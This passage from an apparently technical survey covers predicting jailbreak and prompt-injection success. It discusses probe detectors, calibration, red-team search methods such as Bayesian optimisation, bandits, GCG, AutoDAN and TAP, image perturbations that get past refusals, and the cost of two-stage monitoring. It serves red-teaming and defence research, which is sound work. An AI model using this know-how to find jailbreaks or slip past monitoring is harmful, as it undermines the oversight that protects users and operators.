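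A predictor's average performance across collections of attacks is a poor guide to its performance on any one of them. The Llama probe caught 99% of the injections in a collection of attacks on tool-using agents but only 43% of the HarmBench requests. A probe built the same way on Qwen3.5 2B caught none of those injections.

The size of the held-out group also matters. When Fomin held out both collections of plain harmful requests at once instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. A tester who expects entirely new kinds of attack should hold out all the collections of a given kind together.

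### What a better reading point recovers

In response to these findings, David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, add a short instruction to classify the input after the user's message. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the reply to the user stays the same. David and Fomin tested this on 13 collections, again leaving out one at a time, and compared each malicious collection with a shared pool of harmless prompts. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, relative to a probe with no added instruction.

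| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Asks for a classification as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Asks for a classification as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

The instruction that names the real classes raised the AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. Meaningless labels did about as well, which suggests that the request to classify matters more than the criterion. On Llama, the average AUROC rose from about 90 to 94. If shuffled data would have given about 99.6, as it did for Fomin's Llama probe, the instruction recovers roughly two fifths of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of collections.

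The criterion does matter at a strict cut-off. With a limit of 1% false alarms, the Llama probe caught on average 31% of malicious prompts with no added text, 22% with the meaningless labels and 51% with the real labels, so even then it missed nearly half. The improvement is in how the probe ranks prompts, so a cut-off chosen on old data may still be wrong on new data. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe now detects harmfulness itself, because the added instruction is also a pattern of wording.

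### From detecting attacks to predicting success

All three studies label prompts as malicious or harmless, so their accuracy figures do not apply to predicting whether an attack will succeed. Luo and colleagues' reversal shows that even the direction of a score may change between the two tasks. A success probe can still have the same weakness as a detector, because it too can learn the wording of its training prompts.

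The activations also remain useful. Luo and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same attention measurements, using attack success as the label. Its AUROC on the templated requests was 0.930 when no request appeared in both the training and test data, and 0.875 (95% interval 0.800 to 0.939) when they tested on a template left out of training. With randomly shuffled labels it was 0.497. The shuffled-label test is worth copying, because a score well above 0.5 means that information about the test data has leaked into training.

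The 0.875 looks much better than what Kirch and colleagues found for unfamiliar attacks, but it comes from an easier test. Luo and colleagues' templates are five fixed texts wrapped around plain requests, whereas the methods Kirch and colleagues left out of training differ far more from one another. Three of the five templates also produced only two successes each, so the result depends mostly on the other two templates. On 350 more varied jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, a classifier trained and tested the same way reached only 0.725.

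### Compare with trivial baselines

Before doing any heavy computation, a tester often knows an attack's family, its length, the words it contains, and how often attacks succeed on other models by the same developer. Each of these can serve as a predictor. The tester should report how much a more computationally demanding predictor improves on the strongest of them, using the same split of the data. If the improvement is close to zero, the demanding predictor adds little to what the tester already knew, however high its accuracy.

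*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applied this test to a related problem. A small model may refuse a factual question it can't answer, or it may invent an answer. Kazei trained probes to predict which it would do from its activations before the first word of its response. These refusals concern missing knowledge rather than safety, but the comparison works the same way. Kazei subtracted the accuracy of the best of four baselines from the probes' accuracy. The baselines use only the question and its labels. One uses word counts, and the others use features such as length and the year mentioned, then add the subject area and the expected difficulty.

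The probe beat the best baseline by 16.3 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B and by 7.4 on Qwen3 1.7B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between splits. Another probe on Qwen3 was 98.2% accurate at recognising questions about events after the model's training data ended, but a baseline without activations reached 95.2%, mostly by using the year in the question.

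A small positive margin can come from selection alone. Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, and the best of 29 noisy results tends to be higher than the best of four even when the activations contain nothing useful. Choosing the layer on the training data alone avoids this. The questions also came from 21 files of similar items, and Kazei didn't keep each file entirely within the training set or the test set. Near-copies may therefore have inflated the results, though probably the baselines' results too.

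For jailbreaks, the hardest baseline to beat is usually one that predicts success from the attack family. Luo and colleagues gave one such baseline the actual success rate of each template, which a real tester would have to estimate. It reached an AUROC of about 0.77, against 0.930 for the success classifier, so the classifier had learned something about individual requests. The second judge's 14 successes were too few to show this. On WildJailbreak, which has no templates, a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.651. The advantage of reading activations there was 0.077, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.139. A tester might reasonably decide that such a small gain doesn't justify the extra work.

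Computing the AUROC within each family also removes this effect, but it needs a lot of data. The 27 successes and 73 failures on templated requests form 1,971 pairs. Only 15% of them share a template, so the overall AUROC was mostly a comparison between templates. After Luo and colleagues adjusted for template, the harm score's AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.333, so the reversal was weaker but still present.

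For forecasts about whole models, the equivalent baseline is the average rate of the provider's other models, as in the tests by Helm and colleagues.

### Precision at the intended cut-off

Someone who acts on every prompt scored above a cut-off needs to know what share of those prompts will succeed. Suppose a tester has 10,000 injection attempts and 2% of them work, about the share that Damianakis and Psounis found among distinct entries to two competitions. That makes 200 successes and 9,800 failures. A predictor that flags 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures will flag 160 + 980 = 1,140 attempts, of which only 160, or 14%, succeed.

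Flagged attacks succeed seven times as often as attacks in the whole set, but six out of seven flags are false alarms. The predictor is still useful to a red team, which can find 160 of the 200 working attacks with about a ninth of the runs.

In general, if π is the base rate, TPR the share of successes that the predictor catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then

precision = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)].

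The base rate depends heavily on how the attempts were collected. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that 83.2% of the prompts people chose to submit to a competition succeeded, compared with 7.7% of the far larger number they tried out in its playground. The table applies the same predictor, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, to both rates and to two others.

| Base rate | Precision | Enrichment over the base rate |
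|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 7.0 times |
| 7.7% (playground) | 40% | 5.2 times |
| 50% (balanced test set) | 89% | 1.8 times |
| 83.2% (submissions) | 98% | 1.2 times |

A predictor tested on a balanced set can therefore have 89% precision in its developers' results and 14% in use, with no change in its AUROC. To reach even 50% precision at a base rate of 2% while catching 80% of the successful attacks, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 1.6% of the failed ones.

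### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its forecasts match the observed success rates. For example, about 30% of the prompts with a forecast of 30% should succeed. To check this, the tester groups prompts by forecast and compares each group's average forecast with its observed success rate. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same when the tester adds a constant to every score or stretches the scale.

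A predictor trained on balanced data, as Kirch and colleagues' was, will be poorly calibrated in most real settings. If only the base rate differs, converting the forecast to odds and multiplying by π/(1 − π) corrects it, where π is the fraction of real attempts that succeed. The success probe in the earlier example gave one prompt a probability of 0.73, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. If only 2% of real attempts succeed, the corrected odds are 2.7 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.055, a probability of about 5%.

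This formula can't correct the errors that new kinds of prompts cause. The figures below are for a version of Luo and colleagues' harm score, so they measure detection, but a success score has the same problem when the attacks change.

| Test prompts | AUROC | Average gap between forecast and observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 4.5 percentage points |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 20.3 |
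| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 36.6 |

The ranking got worse but remained useful, while the probabilities became nearly meaningless. Cut-offs become unreliable too. Across Fomin's collections, the best cut-off for the Llama probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Luo and colleagues set a cut-off to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak it caught 3% of the harmful prompts, but one suited to that data would have caught 25%. A sudden change in the number of flagged prompts is a warning sign that the cut-off may no longer suit the data.

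Recalibrating on the original data doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Luo and colleagues did so, the average gap fell from 4.5 to 0.9 points on that data but rose from 4.1 to 17.1 on English prompts they had passed through a translation system. It is safer to recalibrate on a labeled sample of attempts from the setting where the predictor will run.

### Intervals

The correlation of −0.795 between JinaCLIP distance and attack success on GPT-4o came from twelve font sizes. The standard interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation, which converts *r* to a value *z* whose error is approximately normal:

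*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3).

For *r* = −0.795 and *n* = 12, *z* is −1.085 and the standard error is 1/√9 = 0.333. The range within 1.96 standard errors of *z* is −1.738 to −0.432, which converts back to correlations of −0.94 to −0.41. The data are compatible with anything from a nearly perfect relation to one that accounts for only 17% of the variance. With the same correlation and 100 points, the interval would be −0.86 to −0.71.

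Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the points are independent draws from one pattern. All twelve points use the same prompts, and some of the correlations change sign when the two illegible font sizes are removed. A scatter plot would show the influence of those two font sizes, which can't be seen from the interval.

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mainly on the number of cases in the rarer group. Luo and colleagues' AUROC of 0.220 is based on 27 successes and has an interval of 0.109 to 0.343. On Qwen2.5 7B, the same 100 prompts produced ten successes, and the harm score had an AUROC of 0.163 with a wider interval of 0.024 to 0.358. A tester who expects 2% of attempts to succeed needs about 1,350 attempts to collect 27 successes.

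Reusing the same requests makes a dataset look larger than it is. Luo and colleagues computed 23 AUROC values across different models, attacks and judges. Twelve had intervals entirely below 0.5, and none had an interval entirely above it. But all 23 drew on one pool of 200 requests, and the researchers calculate that together they are equivalent to about 2.5 independent results. The combined AUROC estimate is 0.313, with an interval of 0.212 to 0.422.

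They obtained that interval with a clustered bootstrap. In its simplest form, this method draws requests at random with replacement, keeping every attempt on each one, and recomputes the AUROC. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If this range is much wider than one from resampling single attempts, the tester had been treating related attempts as independent evidence. The two ranges can also be nearly the same, as they were when Luo and colleagues checked translated and paraphrased versions of the same prompts.

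### Retest after each model update

A new version of the target model can change how often attacks succeed, how they rank against each other, or both. A score computed from the text alone stays the same after the update, and a probe trained on the old version's activations may not fit those of the new one.

The retest repeats a fixed set of attempts with the same judge and settings. If the predictor still ranks the attempts well but the success rate has changed, the tester only needs to recalibrate it and choose a new cut-off. If the predictor no longer beats the baselines, it needs new training data. Each retest also needs some recent attacks, partly because a score becomes less accurate once people optimise prompts against it.

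One response per prompt is too few for comparing versions of a model. Luo and colleagues sent the same 100 templated requests to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. With one response from each model, the outcomes differed on 64% of requests, but random variation between responses would have produced differences on 54% even if the models had been equally vulnerable to each request. When the researchers instead counted an attack as successful if any of five responses succeeded, the models differed on 81% of requests, compared with 29% expected from chance. Two versions of one model will probably differ less than three unrelated models, so random variation could easily hide or imitate the effect of an update.

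Saved results from earlier tests also need checking. In five of twelve experiments, Luo and colleagues' software attached old responses and scores to the wrong requests when it resumed an interrupted run. They confirmed the fault by comparing the scores of identical prompts, which should have matched exactly, and then regenerated the affected results.

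## Choosing which attacks to try in red teaming

A red team usually has more candidate attacks than it can run. With a predictor, the team can score every candidate, run only the most promising ones on the target model, and use the judged responses to improve the predictor before choosing the next batch. Attackers can use the same method to send fewer suspicious prompts, which also makes them harder to notice. Even a predictor that the team never updates can help. In the earlier example with 10,000 injection attempts, the flagged attacks succeeded seven times as often as the whole set.

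A predictor saves queries to the target, but the other steps can take more compute. *JailbreakSkill* (2026), for example, limits target queries but also needs a separate model to write each prompt and a judge to score each response. A predictor is most useful when the target is slow or expensive to query and everything else runs on the team's own machines with little compute.

### Bayesian red teaming

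Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed an early method of this kind in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. They searched pools of 63,000 to 1 million messages, written by people or language models, for ones that would make a chatbot reply offensively. Their main target was BlenderBot 3B, an early open chatbot. A classifier scored each exchange from −1 to 1, and they counted any score above 0 as a success, so the method looked for bad behaviour in general rather than ways around refusals.

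The method first runs a random sample of prompts. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that prompts with similar sentence embeddings get similar scores. For every untested prompt, the Gaussian process gives an estimated score and a margin of uncertainty, which is smaller for prompts that resemble tested ones. To choose what to run next, the method computes each prompt's expected improvement:

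EI = E[max(*f* − *f*⁺, 0)]

where *f* is the prompt's unknown score, *f*⁺ is the score to beat and E means the average over the possible values of *f*.

Suppose the score to beat is 0. Prompt A has an estimate of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and prompt B has an estimate of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A has the better estimate, but B has the larger expected improvement, 0.052 compared with 0.008, because its score could turn out much higher than its estimate. Using the formula therefore means trying some unfamiliar prompts. Lee and colleagues also subtract a penalty for wording that overlaps with successes already found, since the search could otherwise use up its queries on near-copies of one good prompt.

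The table shows how many of 20,000 queries succeeded. The third column shows a simple baseline that runs the prompts a classifier rates as most offensive in themselves. In the last column, the Gaussian process also uses that rating.

| Pool of prompts | Random choice | Most offensive prompts | Bayesian method | Bayesian method with offensiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
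| Written by the model OPT | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% |

On the Bloom pool, the basic Bayesian method found about 2,060 successes, and choosing at random would have taken roughly 258,000 queries to find as many. On Bot Adversarial Dialogue, the method only halved the number of queries needed.

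The simple baseline did better than the basic Bayesian method on three of the five pools. On the last three pools, learning from results added almost nothing to the baseline. Part of the baseline's strength may be an artefact, because the classifier scored the prompt and reply together, so an offensive prompt could raise the score whatever the chatbot said. When Lee and colleagues removed the offensive prompts from the Bloom pool, the baseline succeeded 3.1% of the time and the Bayesian method 6.4%. After the same change to ConvAI2, both succeeded 3.4% of the time.

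Learning from results helped most where choosing passages by their offensiveness rating worked worse than choosing at random. In a test in which GPT-3 continued passages of text, the passages rated most toxic led to toxic continuations 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for random passages. The Bayesian method used the same rating but reached 59.1%, because it could learn from the responses how much weight to give the rating.

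### Later methods

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to jailbreaks and a much larger set of candidates. They paired 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics collected from the internet. Before each attempt, a small neural network used sentence embeddings to score 500 random pairs. An attacker model then turned the one chosen pair into a prompt, and the network learned from the judge's verdict on the attempt.

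The system draws a random score for each pair from a range centred on the network's forecast, instead of computing expected improvement. The range is wider for unfamiliar pairs, so an unfamiliar pair sometimes gets the highest score. The researchers compared a version with wide ranges, which explores more, with one that mostly repeats what has worked. Each version made 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B.

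| How the system chose pairs | Successful attempts | Distinct harmful requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 |
| Network, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Network, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 |

With less exploration, the network found five times as many successes as random choice but only 22% more distinct requests. A team that wants varied examples for safety training would get more from the version that explores more, even though its success rate is about a third of the other version's. The same judge trained the network and counted the successes, so the network may also have learned which prompts the judge gets wrong.

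The network's training partly transferred to another target. After training on Mistral 7B, the less exploratory version succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3 70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random choice and 45.0% for a network trained on Llama itself. The network learned more slowly and succeeded less often when Zymet and colleagues replaced its sentence embeddings, which came from an encoder trained to group sentences by meaning, with embeddings from an ordinary language model.

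Each run took 70 to 120 GPU-hours. Runs that chose at random took about as long, because most of the compute goes to writing the prompts, answering them and judging the answers. The predictor raised the number of successes per query but did not reduce the compute each query needed.

A red team may also want to choose between known attack methods rather than single prompts. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between 70 jailbreak methods as a multi-armed bandit problem, which means finding the best of several options while trying them. Testing every method on 1,000 requests takes 70,000 responses. A bandit algorithm tries one method on each request and shifts towards the methods that work, so it needs only about 1,000 responses.

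*Red-Bandit* (2025) uses a bandit algorithm to choose between attack styles such as role-play, and treats the styles chosen most often as a diagnosis of the target's weaknesses. That diagnosis is more reliable for the styles chosen often than for the rejected ones. A bandit stops trying a style after a few early failures, so there may be very little evidence that the style is ineffective.

Other methods select informative prompts as well as successful ones. *MultiBreak* favoured prompts with high success rates and prompts on which its target models and judges disagreed. Disagreement can show where a model's behaviour is uncertain, but it can also come from a judge's error, which gives no information about the target. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) try to map whole regions of inputs on which a system fails in *ATLAS-AL*, but they have tested this only on toy problems.

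### Cheaper scoring during a search

Attacks such as GCG build a prompt over many rounds, and scoring the variants in each round takes most of the time. GCG scores a variant by its loss, which is lower the more likely the target model is to begin its reply with a particular agreeing phrase. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, used GPT-2, a much smaller model, to score all the variants, and the target to score a random few. The target then scored the variants GPT-2 had ranked best, checking only a handful if the two models' rankings of the random few were similar and more if they were not.

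On Llama 2 7B, this cut the time per round from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds and raised the attack success rate from 69% to 81%, judged by checking replies for refusal phrases. The paper's headline speed-up of 5.6 times also includes a separate change, which alone made the search 3.4 times as fast. Zhao and colleagues found that measuring agreement once and reusing the result worked less well, because agreement between the models varies from one set of variants to another. A surrogate trained on the target's answers might agree with the target more often than GPT-2 does.

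*Refusal Before Decoding* instead takes the score from the target model's own early layers. The researchers trained probes to distinguish requests that a model should refuse from harmless ones. On held-out prompts, the best probes in the first half of each network were 99.2% to 99.5% accurate. They then used the probes in AutoDAN, an attack that repeatedly rewords a jailbreak template and keeps the best versions. Scoring a version with a probe requires running only the layers up to the one the probe reads, whereas the original attack runs each version through the whole model.

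The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests. The ranges cover all the probes the researchers tried on each model. For the last column, they reversed the score, so the search kept the versions that the probe rated most likely to be refused.

| Target model | Template without a search | Full-model score | Probe score | Reversed probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 100% | 92–100% | 90–99% |
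| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 87% | 82–96% | 89–92% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0% | 89% | 28–82% | Not tested |

On the two small models, the search did about as well when it chose the rewordings the probe scored lowest as when it chose those the probe scored highest. The probe therefore contributed almost nothing to success on these models, where rewording the template many times and checking the results was enough.

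The probe seems to have mattered more on the 27-billion-parameter model. The search succeeded on 28% to 32% of requests when guided by first-layer probes and on 79% to 82% when guided by tenth-layer probes, so the quality of the guidance made a large difference. Without a random or reversed score for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 82% the search would have achieved on its own.

At the tenth layer, the probes cut the time per round on this model by 60% to 72% but lowered the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The number of full responses didn't fall by the same proportion, because the target still had to respond fully to the top-ranked prompts in every round.

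The researchers also found that a probe's accuracy didn't reliably show how useful it would be in the search, since accuracy hardly varied between layers. This is probably another mismatch between the label and the task, because the probes learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the search has to rank different wordings of the same harmful request.

### Low loss and failed attacks

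GCG normally keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, showed that this suffix often fails while many others with higher losses succeed. They traced some of the failures to the first word of the reply. The loss is an average over all the tokens of the agreeing phrase, so it can be low even when the loss on the first token is high. The model may then start with "Sorry", and it usually goes on to refuse.

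Suppose the phrase has 20 tokens. With suffix A, the first token has a loss of 3 and the others 0.05 each, for an average of about 0.20. With suffix B, every token has a loss of 0.3. GCG selects A because its average loss is lower, but the chance that the model starts with the right token is about 5% (e⁻³) with A and about 74% (e⁻⁰·³) with B.

Liao and Sun tested suffixes on 30 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. The suffix with the lowest loss worked for 20% of the requests. When they tried every suffix the search generated, at least one worked for 77%. This comparison makes loss look less useful than it is, because it compares one attempt with a huge number of them. A fairer comparison is with a suffix chosen at random. Each request they broke had about 12,300 working suffixes on average. If the search generated about 192,000 suffixes per request, as in a later experiment in the same paper,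 a random suffix would have worked around 5% of the time. On this rough estimate, choosing by loss is about four times as good as choosing at random.

Liao and Sun themselves note that suffixes with lower loss are more likely to work. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) likewise found that successful attempts had lower losses on average than failed ones throughout the search. A red team could therefore use the loss to shortlist attacks and then test every attack on the list. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) also describes the averaged loss as unreliable, and reports that exploring a broader set of suffixes gave higher success in less time.

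In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of score matters by changing only the score in a search. They attacked Llama 2 7B with 100 harmful requests.

| Score that guided the search | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1% |
| Share of the request's main words that appear in the response | 2% |
| Probability of an agreeing opening | 8% |
| Harmfulness of the full response | 59% |

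With a random score, this search achieves almost nothing, unlike the one in *Refusal Before Decoding*. The agreeing opening helped a little, but most of the useful information was in the response itself. In Wu and colleagues' main tests, the search needed an average of 877 target responses per request, so scoring full responses suits an open model that the team runs itself better than a paid service.

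### Why the highest scores disappoint

Choosing the highest-scoring candidates selects both for good attacks and for attacks that the predictor overestimates. Suppose a score is the sum of a candidate's real promise and an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top score among 1,000 candidates will be about 4.6 above the average, but only about 2.3 of that will be promise, and the rest will be error. Choosing by score is still worthwhile because the top candidate is far more promising than a typical one.

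The problem gets worse if a few candidates score highly because of a flaw in the predictor. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gets the maximum score but never works. A team that picks the top ten out of 100 candidates will probably pick none of these. But a pool of 100,000 would contain about 100 of them, and they would fill all ten places. The predictor's overall accuracy would be almost the same in both cases.

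In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) score attacks by estimating how likely the target is to give a harmful answer. They follow the target's most probable next tokens to get up to 256 short openings, have a judge model label each one, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They first tested the score on 30 harmful requests in 18 jailbreak templates, with 100 responses to each combination. The rank correlation between the score and the success rate was 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the target. Choosing the highest-scoring template for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many successes as choosing templates at random.

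They then used the score to guide TAP, the attack in which a second model writes and refines prompts.

| Target model | Search guided by a judge: final prompt works | Search guided by the score: at least one prompt works | Search guided by the score: top-scoring prompt works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to Llama 8B | 64.2% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 17.5% |
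| Mistral 7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 36.7% |

The score guided the search to working prompts about as well as the judge did, but it was poor at picking one of them at the end. This is probably because the prompts that survive a search all have high scores, so the differences between their scores are largely error. The original templates were easy to rank because they ranged from useless to very effective.

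When the judge chose the final prompt instead, success rose to the level in the middle column. The rise was inevitable because the same judge also defined success, and a different judge might reject some of its choices. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend running both kinds of search, since at least one succeeded in 78.4% of cases on Llama. But running both takes twice as many queries, and the paper's main results don't include the obvious comparison with two runs of the judge-guided search.

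### Optimising the predictor itself

An attacker can alter a candidate to improve its score instead of choosing from existing candidates. Balakrishnan and Mendapara used the distance between the embeddings of a prompt's text and a picture of that prompt as the score. This distance had correlated with attack success across font sizes and distortions. They started with pictures that were hard to read and changed the pixels, within a fixed limit, to bring each picture's embedding closer to the text's. They computed the embeddings with four encoders and never queried the target models. Each row of the table shows attack success before and after the changes for the same 50 prompts.

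| Original picture | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 0% → 16% | 0% → 22% | 78% → 72% | 40% → 54% |
| 6px type | 0% → 2% | 0% → 2% | 44% → 58% | 54% → 64% |
| 8px type | 0% → 10% | 0% → 8% | 88% → 82% | 68% → 64% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 0% → 8% | 0% → 14% | 86% → 74% | 76% → 64% |
| Heavy blur | 0% → 10% | 0% → 28% | 52% → 72% | 44% → 54% |

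The zeros arise because the researchers kept only prompts that worked on GPT-4o and Claude as text but failed on both as degraded pictures. They preferred prompts that worked again as clear pictures. The rates for these two models could therefore only rise, and sending the unaltered pictures a second time might have produced a few successes by chance. Averaged over the five rows, success rose by 9 percentage points on GPT-4o and 15 on Claude, but by only 2 on Mistral and 4 on Qwen3-VL, whose failures didn't affect the selection. Mistral and Qwen3-VL also had less room to improve, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Claude's rise of 28 points under heavy blur is probably too large to be chance.

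Mistral's rate fell from 86% to 74%, a difference of six prompts, which could be chance by itself. But its rate fell in three of the five rows, and in the row with the largest fall, its refusals rose from one to seven.

Once the models could read the text, they often refused. At 6px, the changes cut the number of pictures that GPT-4o couldn't read from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded. Claude improved most under heavy blur, where its empty responses fell from 39 to 14. Refusals didn't rise in every case, since Claude's fell from 27 to 19 for the rotated pictures.

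These results show why a correlation between a measure and attack success may not hold once the measure is optimised. Across font sizes, legibility affected both the distance and the success rate, so the two changed together. Altering the pixels changes the distance directly, but it raises the success rate only if it also helps the target read the text or makes the target less likely to refuse. Similarly, the success rate fell when Ball, Hasrati and colleagues put too much weight on suffix push.

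The method needs fewer queries to the target but takes about 2.5 hours of computation per picture. If each picture in the table needed a separate run, the whole experiment took around 625 hours. A red team with permission to query the target could test many ordinary variations in that time.

### Random controls and unselected samples

A red team can test whether a predictor helps by running the same search with random scores and the same number of target queries. A comparable test for Balakrishnan and Mendapara's pictures would have been to add random pixel changes of the same size. Another useful control is to repeat the first round of an attack instead of adapting it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that adapting a jailbreak to the target's responses over several rounds worked no better than running the first round several times. Without that comparison, the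 extra successes would have looked like the result of adaptation.

Random choice may also be enough when a company only wants to know which subjects its model handles worst. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared jailbreaks that experts had assembled from a set of components with random combinations of the same components. The experts' jailbreaks succeeded more often on every model. On the two most vulnerable models, however, both approaches produced nearly the same ranking of the ten model-subject pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

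The attack that scores best in a search needs to be tested again on new responses before anyone reports its success rate. Suppose a team tries 20 attacks ten times each, and each attack has a true success rate of 30%. The best-scoring attack will appear to work about 58% of the time on average, but it would work only about 30% of the time on new responses. The same effect occurs outside red teaming. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study of automated searches for reward rules that help software agents learn, one search method scored higher than another on one task, but re-evaluation didn't confirm its lead.

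Finally, the team can use part of its budget to run a random sample of the candidates that the predictor rejected. In the earlier example with 10,000 injection attempts, 40 of the 8,860 rejected attempts would have succeeded, but the team wouldn't know about them. If it ran 300 randomly chosen rejected attempts, it would expect to find one or two successes, each representing about 30 in the whole rejected group. It would find none about a quarter of the time, and that result would still be compatible with nearly 90 missed attacks. The sample also provides training data on the kinds of attempts the predictor rejects, which the team would otherwise never run. Without that data, the predictor's mistakes on those attempts could persist through every update.

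## Sorting incoming prompts for closer inspection

Unlike a red team, a company that runs a model can't choose which attacks it receives. Checking every exchange (a user's prompt and the model's reply) with a classifier as capable as the model could double the cost of the service. Companies therefore score all exchanges with a method that needs little compute, and send only those above a threshold to a classifier that needs more compute or to a person. Perplexity can serve as the first score, but it misses fluent attacks. Anthropic and Google have both turned to probes, which reuse activations that the target model already computes.

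### Harm, attack or likely success

A company has to decide whether the low-compute score should measure how harmful an answer would be, how much the prompt looks like an attack, or how likely the attack is to succeed. These measures often give different results, as some invented cases show.

| Prompt | Harmful if answered | Looks like an attack | Likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for help making a toxin | Yes | No | No |
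| The same request in a well-known jailbreak | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same request in a disguise new to the model | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Line hidden in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate | Not obviously | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Jailbreak used to get a rude limerick | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

Sorting prompts by predicted success lets reviewers focus on attacks that the model is likely to fail to refuse. With the predictor from the earlier injection example, reviewers who read only flagged attacks would find about seven times as many successful ones as reviewers who read the same number of attacks chosen at random.

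However, failed attempts are also informative. A user who has asked for the same weapon in a dozen ways has shown intent, and the next attempt may work. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers still broke every frontier model, although safety work had made this much harder. Defenders can also learn about new methods from failed attempts before anyone gets them to work. An attack that fails on one version of a model may succeed on the next, so a score that predicts success needs new labels after each update, whereas a request for a toxin is harmful whichever version receives it.

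This stability is the main argument for sorting by harm. A developer can write rules for what counts as harmful and generate training examples from them without attacking the target model. But reviewers then spend time on requests the model would have refused, and harmless-looking injections get through. Sorting by attack likelihood can catch those injections and reveal new attack methods, but it also flags harmless requests, such as one for a limerick.

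A company can use scores for harm, predicted success and attack likelihood to make different decisions. Harm is the better basis for blocking, because a low predicted success shouldn't clear a dangerous request. Predicted success is more useful for deciding which flagged cases a person reads first, and attack likelihood for collecting new attack methods. The probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described were trained to detect harm, and another well-known probe was trained to detect high stakes. None of them were trained on labels of attack success.

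### What two stages cost and catch

Let *c* be the cost of the probe as a fraction of the full classifier's cost, and *e* the share of exchanges that the probe escalates. Let *r* be the share of harmful exchanges that the probe escalates, and *s* the share of those that the classifier then catches. Compared with running the full classifier on everything,

cost = *c* + *e*, and share caught = *r* × *s*.

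Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. The probe checks every exchange with 0.1% of the compute the classifier would need, and sends 5% of the traffic to the classifier. Together they use 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every exchange. If the probe escalates 90% of the harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the harmful exchanges, or 855. The probe misses 100 and the classifier misses another 45.

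Lowering the probe's threshold increases both the amount of inspection needed and the share of attacks caught. The probe's catch rates below are invented, but real ones usually level off in a similar way as the threshold falls.

| Escalated | Caught by the probe | Total cost | Caught overall | Extra classifier runs per additional case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 1.1% | 66.5% | – |
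| 5% | 90% | 5.1% | 85.5% | about 210 |
| 10% | 95% | 10.1% | 90.3% | about 1,050 |
| 20% | 98% | 20.1% | 93.1% | about 3,500 |

The best threshold depends on how much a missed case matters compared with a few thousand classifier runs. No probe threshold can raise the overall detection rate above 95%, because the classifier misses one harmful exchange in 20.

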